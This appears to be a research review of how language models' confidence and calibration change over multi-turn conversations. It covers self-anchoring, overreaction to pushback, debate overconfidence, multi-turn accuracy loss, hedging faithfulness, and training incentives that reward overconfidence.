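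The main findings held for GPT-4o on a harder version of the latitude questions. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence by 0.14. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.44 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.08 times for agreeing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed its first answer less often when it could see it (18.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the answer was hidden). The researchers could not read o1-preview's token probabilities, so they could not tell whether its confidence rose too, and they tested it on only 150 questions per condition.

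These figures come from the July 2025 preprint. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, when the models were already old.

### Whether it matters whose answer it is

Kim and Kang's finding that an answer's probability depends on the text before it suggests that the rise in confidence could merely reflect repetition. A prompt that already contains "My answer is b" could make another "b" more likely, regardless of what the model would otherwise answer about the city. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from those probabilities, so they had to rule this out.

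The researchers first checked whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. In an easy task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and in one condition they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own visible ones, so it was still using the question. This rules out blind copying when the right answer is obvious, but it is weaker evidence about questions on which the model is unsure, because it then has less reason to reject an earlier answer.

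Another possible explanation was that the model gives more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge it recalls from training. To remove this advantage for the earlier answer, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed its earlier answers less often when it could see them (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

In the most informative control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. Relabeling the answer should not have removed the effect if it came only from the earlier letter being in the prompt, so the effect seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

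There are two reasons for caution. The prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have led Gemma to disregard its answer. The published figures for this control show only how often Gemma changed the answer, not whether the rise in confidence also depends on the label.

In longer conversations, confidence may also rise for reasons unrelated to any earlier answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests the same problems in a baseline context and several altered ones, and reports that the maximum confidence score of 99 was significantly more common in every altered context than in the baseline. This can't explain Kumaran and colleagues' results, since their visible and hidden prompts were almost the same. But a rise in confidence between turn 1 and turn 5 of an ordinary chat is not good evidence of self-reinforcement without a comparison in which the earlier answers are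 hidden.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Kumaran and colleagues read confidence from token probabilities, whereas Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked models to state it. They staged 60 three-round debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After writing each speech, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

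Calibration can be measured in a policy debate even though nobody can look up which side is right. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the debaters as a group win half the time, and their average confidence should be 50%. If it is higher, they are overconfident, and the signed gap is the amount above 50%.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
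| Two copies of one model, told that they are equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies of one model, told that each has exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

When different models debated each other, the signed gap grew from about 23 points to 33. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended by putting their chances of winning at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each model gave its number after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, so both could reasonably have been optimistic in a particular debate. But this difference in information can't explain the averages, because well-calibrated debaters would still average 50% over many debates.

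The last row is the most telling. Those models began at exactly 50%, as instructed, and had drifted to 57% two speeches later, although nothing had happened to favor either side on average. (Most of that rise came between the opening and the rebuttal. The later step was too small to distinguish from chance.)

These results fit the idea that a model becomes more confident as its own words accumulate, but they are weaker evidence for it than the latitude experiment. No condition hid a model's earlier speeches from it. The models were also told to argue one side, which could have made their assessments one-sided even if seeing their earlier speeches had no effect. And the models first rated their confidence after giving a speech, so there is no measurement from before they had written anything. Repeating the debates with each side's speeches attributed to someone else would be useful.

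### A study of newer models, and its problems

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) looked for the same effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question and then received four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, each model also answered the same question five times in separate sessions. The design is sensible because the follow-ups contain neither objections nor evidence.

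Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise. Between the first and last turns, Claude's confidence fell by 0.032, a statistically significant change. GPT-5.2's (+0.007) and Gemini's (+0.001) barely moved. Claude's fall came almost entirely from open-ended questions. On factual questions, no model's confidence changed, but it was already between about 98% and 100% and had almost no room to rise.

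The paper's main claim therefore depends on expected calibration error (ECE). The paper argues that models become better calibrated when they are asked the same question repeatedly in separate sessions, and that seeing their own earlier answers prevents this improvement. The ECE figures are below.

| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
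| Claude, separate sessions | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini, separate sessions | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, separate sessions | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

The paper's interpretation of the rows for separate sessions can't be right. Separate sessions share no memory, so a model's answers in one can't affect its answers in the next, and the error should be the same in all five apart from chance. Instead, Gemini's error falls from 0.327 to 0.005 after the first session and stays there, and the other two models show a similar drop at the same point. The scoring probably differed between the first session and the rest.

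The size of the drop suggests that it may come from how the open-ended answers were scored. Each model answered only 15 questions, five of them open-ended, and even the open-ended answers were scored as right or wrong. If a model is almost certain of all 15 answers and only the five open-ended ones are marked wrong, its ECE is about 5/15, or 0.333. If all 15 are marked right, its ECE is about zero. Gemini's figures almost exactly match these two values. The paper acknowledges that the sharp drops come mainly from open-ended questions, where correctness is "potentially noisy".

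The rows for single conversations have a similar problem. The text describes Gemini's error as flat at about 0.333 across all five turns, but it was 0.199 at turn 2 and 0.066 at turn 4. GPT-5.2's error jumped from 0.059 to 0.629 between consecutive turns. A request to elaborate is unlikely to change a model's calibration that much, but the measured error could easily swing this way if the grader finds a gradable answer in some elaborations and not in others.

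It is also unclear how Harshavardhan measured the changes in confidence. The paper says the estimates came from a follow-up about what the model was most and least confident in, which appeared once per question, but measuring a change between turn 1 and turn 5 requires at least two readings. Overall, the study is poor evidence for or against self-reinforcement in these models. A better version would use several hundred questions with definite answers and ask for the answer and a confidence rating at every turn.

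### Building on an early answer

An earlier answer can also open a gap from the other side, by making later answers worse. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models usually do well and had a simulated user reveal the details one turn at a time. One problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers as soon as it knows the target and the rate will say three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, it has to abandon that answer and start again. (The correct answer is five hours.)

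Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions were split across turns than when the models saw them all at once. Models given all the pieces as a single list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting up the wording was not the main cause. The loss appeared even in two-turn conversations, and it came more from inconsistency than from lost ability. A model's best attempts at a given task were only somewhat worse than with the full instructions, but the difference between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

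Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to models answering too early and then relying on those answers. On the coding and math tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the first full attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Later attempts also grew longer, as if models were patching old solutions when they needed new ones. Even correct programs were 27% longer than correct ones written from complete instructions.

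The timing figures show only a correlation, since models may answer early on the problems they would get wrong anyway. A smaller experiment tests the effect of the conversation history more directly. When the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every detail, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. When GPT-4o received the same details as a list with no prior conversation, it scored 90.9. It had all the information in one message in both cases, so the earlier turns probably account for the remaining 14-point difference.

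Those turns contain the user's messages as well as the model's. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) separated their effects by deleting only the model's replies. This recovered part of the lost accuracy on math problems revealed in the same gradual way.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the problem in real chats. They found that GPT-5.2 had carried over something unwanted from an earlier reply in 14.3% of 729 turns, as judged by another model. The errors included false facts, leftover code and outdated assumptions about the user's request. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked for code using another method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages of the same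 length, all 96 of the errors they rechecked disappeared. This suggests that the length of the conversation did not cause the errors, but the result is less impressive than it looks because the passages contained no earlier answer to carry over.

The same thing happens in more recent models. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) replays gradually revealed tasks and regenerates only the last reply, so every method starts from the same history. On coding problems selected for their difficulty, GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% with the full conversation and 64.4% when a separate program rebuilt the task from the user's messages and discarded most of what the assistant had written. The program worked only if it could not see the assistant's replies while extracting the task, because telling it to ignore them was not enough.

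Deleting the model's earlier replies does not work in every conversation, because users often refer back to them. In one test, models used software tools whose results appeared only in the models' own turns. Deleting those turns reduced every model's success rate to 0%.

These experiments measured the quality of answers but not confidence. They show that a model's earlier answers can lower its accuracy, which opens a gap between confidence and accuracy unless confidence falls too. If Kumaran and colleagues' results also hold for longer tasks, confidence would be more likely to rise than to fall, and a rise would widen the gap further.

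### How firmly models hold on to their answers

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that models often abandon a right answer for a bad reason. This would be rare if seeing an earlier answer always made a model stick to it. In their simplest task, the candidate with priority wins, and if no one has priority, the highest score wins. The model first correctly chose candidate B, who had priority. The user then withdrew B's priority and asked again. In half the cases B also had the highest score, so B was still the right answer.

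Ten open models got every initial question right. After one reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Asking them to reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. The models seemed to treat the loss of one reason as enough to overturn the conclusion, even though their own correct answer was still in the conversation.

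Park and colleagues also tried to block the earlier answer's influence inside the models by preventing the last token of the prompt from drawing on it directly. This is a narrower intervention than hiding the answer. When the answer should have stayed the same, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on the candidate task, did not change on one logic test, and fell by 4.3 and 9.0 points on two others. A strong pull toward the earlier answer should have produced a clearer pattern. However, the test may have missed such a pull, because information about the answer could still pass through the rest of the prompt and the words the model generated next.

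Withdrawing a reason is a mild form of opposition, and Gemma and GPT-4o overreacted to opposition too. The results are therefore consistent with the finding that confidence rises when nothing new is said, but they show that this rise is often too weak to keep a model from abandoning a correct answer.

Some models do keep their earlier answers too long. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. In conversations where the right answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48% of the time, compared with 5% or less for GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer and generation, so a model's age or maker is a poor guide to how often it will keep an outdated answer.

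## The view that the gap is there from the first turn

On the two views so far, the gap appears during the conversation, when the user objects or the model processes its own earlier answer. On a third view, most of the gap exists at the first turn because a model's stated confidence never followed the evidence closely, and a longer conversation only makes this easier to notice.

The experiment with objections gives this view some support. When Llama 3.1 8B stated its confidence on Natural Questions, its ECE before the objection was about four fifths of its ECE afterward. On TriviaQA, the share was about half. The view fits token probability less well, since on TriviaQA that measure's error at the first turn was only about a quarter of its final error.

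### Guessing from clues

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues in which every turn adds a clue. In one game, the model has to name a city. For Bogor, Indonesia, the clues are that it is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. Another game works like Twenty Questions, with a hidden object. Two other sets, GRACE and TrickMe, use quiz questions whose clues become more specific. After each clue, the model gives its best guess and the researchers measure its confidence. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

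This design largely rules out the other two explanations, because nobody disputes the model's guesses and the conversation history contains the clues but not the earlier guesses. The design also makes high confidence at the start easy to recognize as a mistake, because a model told only that the city is in Asia will almost certainly guess wrong.

Because the conversations vary in length, the researchers compare turns by the share of clues seen. The fifth clue of ten and the second of four both count as halfway. Their measure, InfoECE, sorts turns into bins by this share and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

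$$\text{InfoECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of turns in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of turns. If a model has 80% confidence and 10% accuracy in the first half of its conversations, and 90% confidence and 50% accuracy in the second half, its InfoECE is the average of 70 and 40, or 55 points. InfoECE doesn't group answers by confidence as ordinary ECE does, so overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, as it can in the signed gap.

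The table gives InfoECE in points for the two larger models, along with their accuracy. P(Sufficient) is a new measure, explained below.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B, object | Llama 3.1 70B, city | Qwen 2.5 72B, object | Qwen 2.5 72B, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 59.63 | 65.52 | 47.92 | 67.04 |
| P(True) | 67.82 | 79.97 | 42.12 | 57.56 |
| Agreement among samples | 32.99 | 56.88 | 45.69 | 68.93 |
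| P(Sufficient) | 13.05 | 5.27 | 45.86 | 28.32 |
| Accuracy | 33.87% | 18.58% | 32.36% | 16.12% |

Across all four models and four sets, stated confidence and P(True) were mostly off by 40 to 80 points. Asking a model to reason before stating its confidence didn't fix this. Agreement among samples usually had a lower error on the quiz questions, such as 15.91 for Llama 3.1 70B on GRACE.

Some of the figures for Llama 3.1 70B can't be right. On GRACE, its stated confidence after reasoning has an error of 96.04, but the model was right 48.27% of the time, so even complete certainty at every turn would have produced an error of only about 52. By the same reasoning, the 67.82 in the table is about two points too high. The general pattern doesn't depend on these entries, because the Qwen models show it too.

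The gap between Qwen 2.5 72B's confidence and its accuracy was very likely there at the beginning of the city game, although an average over all turns doesn't prove it. If the model had been perfectly calibrated during the first fifth of the game, its stated confidence would have had to be off by about 84 points in the remaining turns. Accuracy generally rose as the model received more clues, so it would have been at least 16% in those turns, and confidence would have had to be about 100%. In a related test on the same game, the model's average stated confidence was only between 73% and 83%.

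### Whether confidence rises with the clues

Confidence can be far too high and still move in the right direction. To check the direction, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which confidence rises} - \text{pairs in which it falls}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If confidence over four turns is 40, 55, 50 and 70, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A $\tau$ of 1 means confidence rose at every turn, and 0 means it had no overall direction.

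Stated confidence scored only 0.18 in the object game and 0.17 in the city game for Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.68 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen's stated confidence therefore followed the clues to a fair degree, though it started much too high. Starting too high is a milder fault than ignoring the evidence, because rescaling could reduce it.

A low tau is also partly justified, because the model may change its guess between turns and be less sure of the new one. The researchers therefore also measured the model's confidence in the correct answer, regardless of its guess. Most scores improved a great deal. One exception was in the city game, where Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence in the correct city tended to fall slightly as clues arrived (−0.11).

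### An empty exchange in place of a clue

Confidence might rise during a conversation because of the clues or just because of the extra turns. To separate the two, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced a clue with a placebo, a question and answer that carry no information. One placebo in the city game establishes that people live in the city, and one in the object game that the object "is what it is".

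P(True) was the measure most easily misled. These are its averages in the city game, in percent:

| Model | Before | After an empty exchange | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.63 | 85.38 | 83.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.16 | 88.14 | 95.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.69 | 35.91 | 50.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.98 | 66.59 | 81.25 |

The empty exchange contained no information that could narrow down the city, but it raised P(True) by 11.75 points for Llama 3.1 8B, more than the real clue did, and by 14.61 points for Qwen 2.5 72B.

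The other two models didn't make this mistake, and in the object game empty exchanges lowered P(True) by an average of 3.91 points. Across five measures, four models and two games, 18 of 40 placebo changes were statistically significant, compared with 27 of 40 changes after real clues. Most of the significant placebo changes were decreases, so these models don't generally grow more confident as a conversation gets longer.

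Llama 3.1 70B's results in the city game count against the strongest version of the view, that confidence has little to do with evidence. When the model reasoned before stating its confidence, its average went from 78.39% to 78.77% after an empty exchange and to 88.41% after a real clue, which is about how a sensible guesser would react. Other results were worse. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B's stated confidence fell by 9.29 points after a real clue in the same game.

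### Asking whether the clues are enough

To measure P(True), researchers ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspected that a different question would work better when the clues fit many answers. For their measure, P(Sufficient), they ask the model whether the clues so far are enough to conclude that the answer is, say, Bogor. The model chooses between yes and no, and they record the probability of "yes".

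For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, this change of question reduced the error from 79.97 to 5.27. The guesses were the same, so the model could evidently tell that its clues were inadequate, even though its other confidence scores did not show it. (An appendix gives errors of 34.70 for the 70B model and 3.82 for the 8B one in this game, but it seems to have swapped the two. The average scores in the placebo test agree with the main table.)

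The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. The other three models had errors between 26.63 and 35.17 in the city game. For Qwen 2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) did slightly worse than P(True) in the object game and about the same on both quiz sets.

P(Sufficient) also changed in the placebo test when it should not have. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, it fell from 14.27% to 2.97% after an empty exchange, though clues that were sufficient before such an exchange are still sufficient after it. The researchers count the drop in the measure's favor, as a penalty for useless information. The error is at least in the cautious direction. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a real clue lowered the score by 12.98 points and an empty exchange lowered it by 11.80, so in that case the measure barely distinguished the two.

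A more basic difficulty is that even a perfect P(Sufficient) can underestimate the chance that a guess is correct. If the clues leave two equally likely cities, the correct answer to "Are the clues enough?" is no, but a guess will be right half the time. P(Sufficient) suits the city game partly because most guesses there are wrong.

### The same problem on single questions

The gap also appears on single questions, as it should if it exists from the start. Across Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and question set, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence averaged 0.433. The models in those experiments saw no earlier answers, and no user contradicted them.

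Kim and Kang also supplied answers and had the models state only the probability that each was correct. On average, the models gave a right answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers equal confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22%. Answers taken from unrelated questions received an average confidence of only 0.183, which shows that the models weren't accepting everything.

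On the models' own answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it carried some information about which ones were right. Stated confidence may mostly reflect how hard the question looks and depend much less on which plausible answer the model is rating, which would reconcile these results. That could help explain why confidence persists after a model changes its answer. If a user talks a model out of a right answer and into a plausible wrong one, the question hasn't changed, so stated confidence might fall by only a few points. Kim and Kang didn't test conversations, so this is a guess.

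Their main result makes it harder to say whether token probability is better calibrated at the first turn. After a bare question, the ECEs of stated confidence and token probability differed by an average of 0.304, and changing the preceding text produced a shift almost as large (0.287). For AUROC, the shift (0.189) was larger than the original difference (0.145). Under each metric, the better of the two measures changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

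Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to erase stated confidence's advantage in AUROC. A low ECE for token probability at the first turn, like Llama's on TriviaQA, may therefore depend on how the researchers phrased the question. The 0.433 for stated confidence doesn't have this problem, because Kim and Kang kept those numbers fixed throughout, though another prompt might have produced different ones.

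### Whether hedging words mean anything

Most users never ask for a number. They see "definitely" or "I think", and Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether such wording reflects a model's own uncertainty. They gave 16 models 1,000 questions from each of ten sets. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each reply into separate claims and rated how decisively the reply expressed each one, from 0 to 1. To estimate the model's underlying confidence in a claim, the researchers generated 20 more replies and checked how many supported it. For a reply with $N$ claims,

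$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

Suppose a model writes that Obama "is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the two claims have decisiveness 1.0 and 0.5, and the extra replies support them 100% and 70% of the time, faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.9.

To score a model, Liu and colleagues averaged faithfulness so that every level of underlying confidence counted equally. With this weighting, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its underlying confidence averages 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often didn't hedge, and their decisiveness was near 1 even when their answers varied widely from sample to sample.

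Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the averages, but only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best of several prompts for each question set. A model that chose its decisiveness at random would score about 0.67, and one that hedged every claim to the same moderate degree would score 0.75, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether hedging carries information. The correlations are more useful, but across question sets, average decisiveness had a statistically significant correlation with average confidence in only two of the 16 models.

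Faithfulness is different from calibration, since a model that consistently repeats a misconception and states it without hedging gets a perfect faithfulness score. But the results show that a reader could learn little from the tone of these models' first replies. Liu and colleagues improved faithfulness by up to 61% with system prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before answering. All the models tested were released before mid-2025, and current assistants may hedge more sensibly.

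### How training could produce the gap

A gap that exists before the conversation starts probably comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to be a useful assistant. The first stage tends to produce good calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why with a simple argument. Take all the responses to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, and call this set $A$. Let $\hat p(A)$ be the total probability the model gives them, and $p(A)$ the share of the training text they make up. The mismatch is

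$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

If we multiply the model's probabilities for everything in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to 1, the training loss changes at a rate whose size at $s = 1$ is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training should tend to make that adjustment. A small $\delta$ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of the numbers a model states when asked.

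The best-known evidence that later training worsens this calibration is now mainly of historical interest. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used part of a multiple-choice exam set to compare OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after assistant training. The base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched its accuracy, but the finished model's probabilities matched much less well.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. It measures calibration over the meanings of answers, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were both fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because predicting text and imitating examples both reward accurate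 probabilities, while preference training doesn't.

Preference training may also reward sounding sure. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to identical responses, from 0 to 3 out of 10 on one copy and from 7 to 10 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, whether or not the response was good. Assistants also gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training, whereas they had used a wider range before it.

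Wording matters as well as numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper on models' reluctance to express uncertainty, reports average scores from one reward model of 4.029 for plain statements, 0.818 for emphatic ones and −1.855 for hedged ones. The scores don't simply rise with confidence, since emphatic statements scored lower than plain ones. But people in the same research relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones, so a model that learns to drop its hedges will sound sure even without writing "definitely".

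Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of math problems, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training. The other adjusts the reward $\hat r$ that a response would get without its confidence score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

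Here $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence. A response that scores 0.4 below average loses a further 0.32 if the model claims 90% confidence, and gains 0.32 if it claims 10%. Neither remedy needs an answer key, but both treat preferred responses as correct, and people sometimes prefer wrong answers.

The other proposed cause is scoring that rewards guessing. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with even a 5% chance of being right will therefore score higher on average if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models not to say "I don't know."

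They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering with probability $p$ of being right is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right expects to lose a point by answering.

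This argument explains why a model would guess, but it doesn't fully explain why the model would express high confidence in its guess. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model that guesses and adds "I'm about 5% sure" gets the same score as one that makes the same guess and sounds certain, so the scoring gives no reason either to report confidence honestly or to exaggerate it. The exaggeration must have another cause, such as reward models that give hedged answers lower scores.

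*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tests this argument experimentally. It finds that training a model only on whether its answers are correct worsens calibration, and that adding a penalty for misplaced confidence improves calibration without reducing accuracy. The model gets 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence $q$. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04. A model with probability $p$ of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting $p$, which gives $p^2$. It therefore can't gain by choosing a wrong answer and reporting low confidence in it.

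*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) goes further by testing reward rules that favor anything from underconfidence to overconfidence. Models tended to develop the bias their reward rule favored. This is good evidence that training can cause overconfidence, but it doesn't show which rewards caused it in any particular commercial assistant. Later training also doesn't damage every kind of confidence. In Liu and colleagues' tests with the best prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model became slightly more faithful at each stage of assistant training, from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55.

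## Why studies disagree on whether confidence rises or falls

Two studies with seemingly opposite findings measured confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked Gemma's confidence in its first answer, even when the model had since chosen the other one, and found that this confidence fell far more than it should have after opposing advice. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured Llama's confidence in whatever answer it was giving at that turn, and found that the model became overconfident after an objection.

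### Confidence in which answer

In the earlier two-option example, a model with 0.80 confidence in its answer hears from an opposing adviser who is right 70% of the time. If it overreacts as much as Gemma did when its answer was hidden, it ends up here:

| | Confidence under Bayes' rule | Model's confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.63 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| Other answer | 0.37 | 0.63 | +0.26 |

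The model now gives the other answer. One researcher could report this event as underconfidence of 0.26, and another could report it as overconfidence of 0.26.

The errors match exactly because the two probabilities must add up to 1, but they can differ when there are more options. Suppose a model gives A 0.80, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each. An adviser then recommends B. The adviser is right 70% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the model should now give A 0.50 and B 0.44. If it instead gives A 0.20, B 0.50, and C and D 0.15 each, it is underconfident in A by 0.30 but overconfident in B, its new answer, by only 0.06, because most of the confidence that A wrongly lost has gone to C and D.

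The link is even looser on open questions, such as the trivia that Llama answered, because average token probabilities for different answers don't add up to 1, and neither do confidence ratings that a model states for each answer separately. But the pattern in the first answer isn't limited to questions with two options. In a four-option version of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues again found that a visible answer raised confidence and that opposing advice had a large effect, although they had to model confidence in the first and final answers separately.

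Some studies measure confidence in the correct answer as well as in the model's current answer. In the object-guessing game of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's P(Sufficient) tracked the clues moderately well for the model's current guess (Kendall's tau of 0.48) and very well for the correct object (0.92). Someone deciding whether to act on a reply needs the result for the current guess.

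### What the confidence should have been

The two studies of opposition also use different standards. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with Bayes' rule, while Zhang, Li and colleagues compared it with an answer key. The invented adviser opposed right and wrong answers alike, so its advice contained no information about the city. If the model in the example was well calibrated at 0.80, its first answer was still right 80% of the time after the advice, and its new answer only 20%. The model is therefore overconfident by 0.43 when judged by the answer key, compared with 0.26 when judged by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is the fairer test of the model's reasoning, because the model couldn't know that the adviser's stated accuracy was false, but it doesn't measure how often the model's answers were right.

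An objection such as "Are you sure?" comes with no stated accuracy, so the right reaction depends on how often users object to right and wrong answers:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Confidence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right. If users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an objection lowers the odds to 0.67 to 1, so confidence should drop to 0.40. If users object to every answer, confidence should stay at 0.80. The simulated user in the Llama experiment objected to every answer, so a loss of confidence that was unjustified there might be sensible with real users.

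Increases in confidence can also be evidence for different things. An increase in the city game may reflect a useful clue, but an increase after blank advice must have another cause.

The type of question also affects whether confidence rises or falls. Harshavardhan's factual questions left confidence almost no room to rise. To avoid this problem with GPT-4o, which got 93% of the original latitude questions right, Kumaran and colleagues moved the wrong option much closer to the right one. Accuracy fell to 77.9%, which left room for confidence to move. On open-ended questions, each elaboration can add claims that might be wrong, so a model may be right to lose some confidence in its reply as a whole. Claude's fall in confidence on such questions is therefore hard to compare with Gemma's rise on questions with two fixed options.

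### Whether the measure of confidence explains the difference

The difference between stated numbers and token probabilities mostly doesn't explain why studies disagree about confidence after an objection, even though the two measures often differ. The table shows how many percentage points ECE rose between turns 1 and 2 in the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, averaged over the three question sets.

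| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Qwen's ECE, like Llama's, rose by similar amounts for token probability and stated confidence, and by much less for agreement among samples. The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice between stated confidence and token probability.

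### The conflict over accuracy

Whether a gap opens also depends on accuracy, and the results on accuracy conflict more directly. Laban and Hayashi found that performance fell by an average of 39% when the details of a task arrived over several turns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared their guessing games with a version in which the model read a short summary of the same clues in one message, and accuracy differed by less than one point on average. In the object game, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with the dialogue (33.9%) than with the summary (32.3%). A 39% loss from the summary score would have left it at about 20%, so accuracy in these games was not too low for a loss of that size to show.

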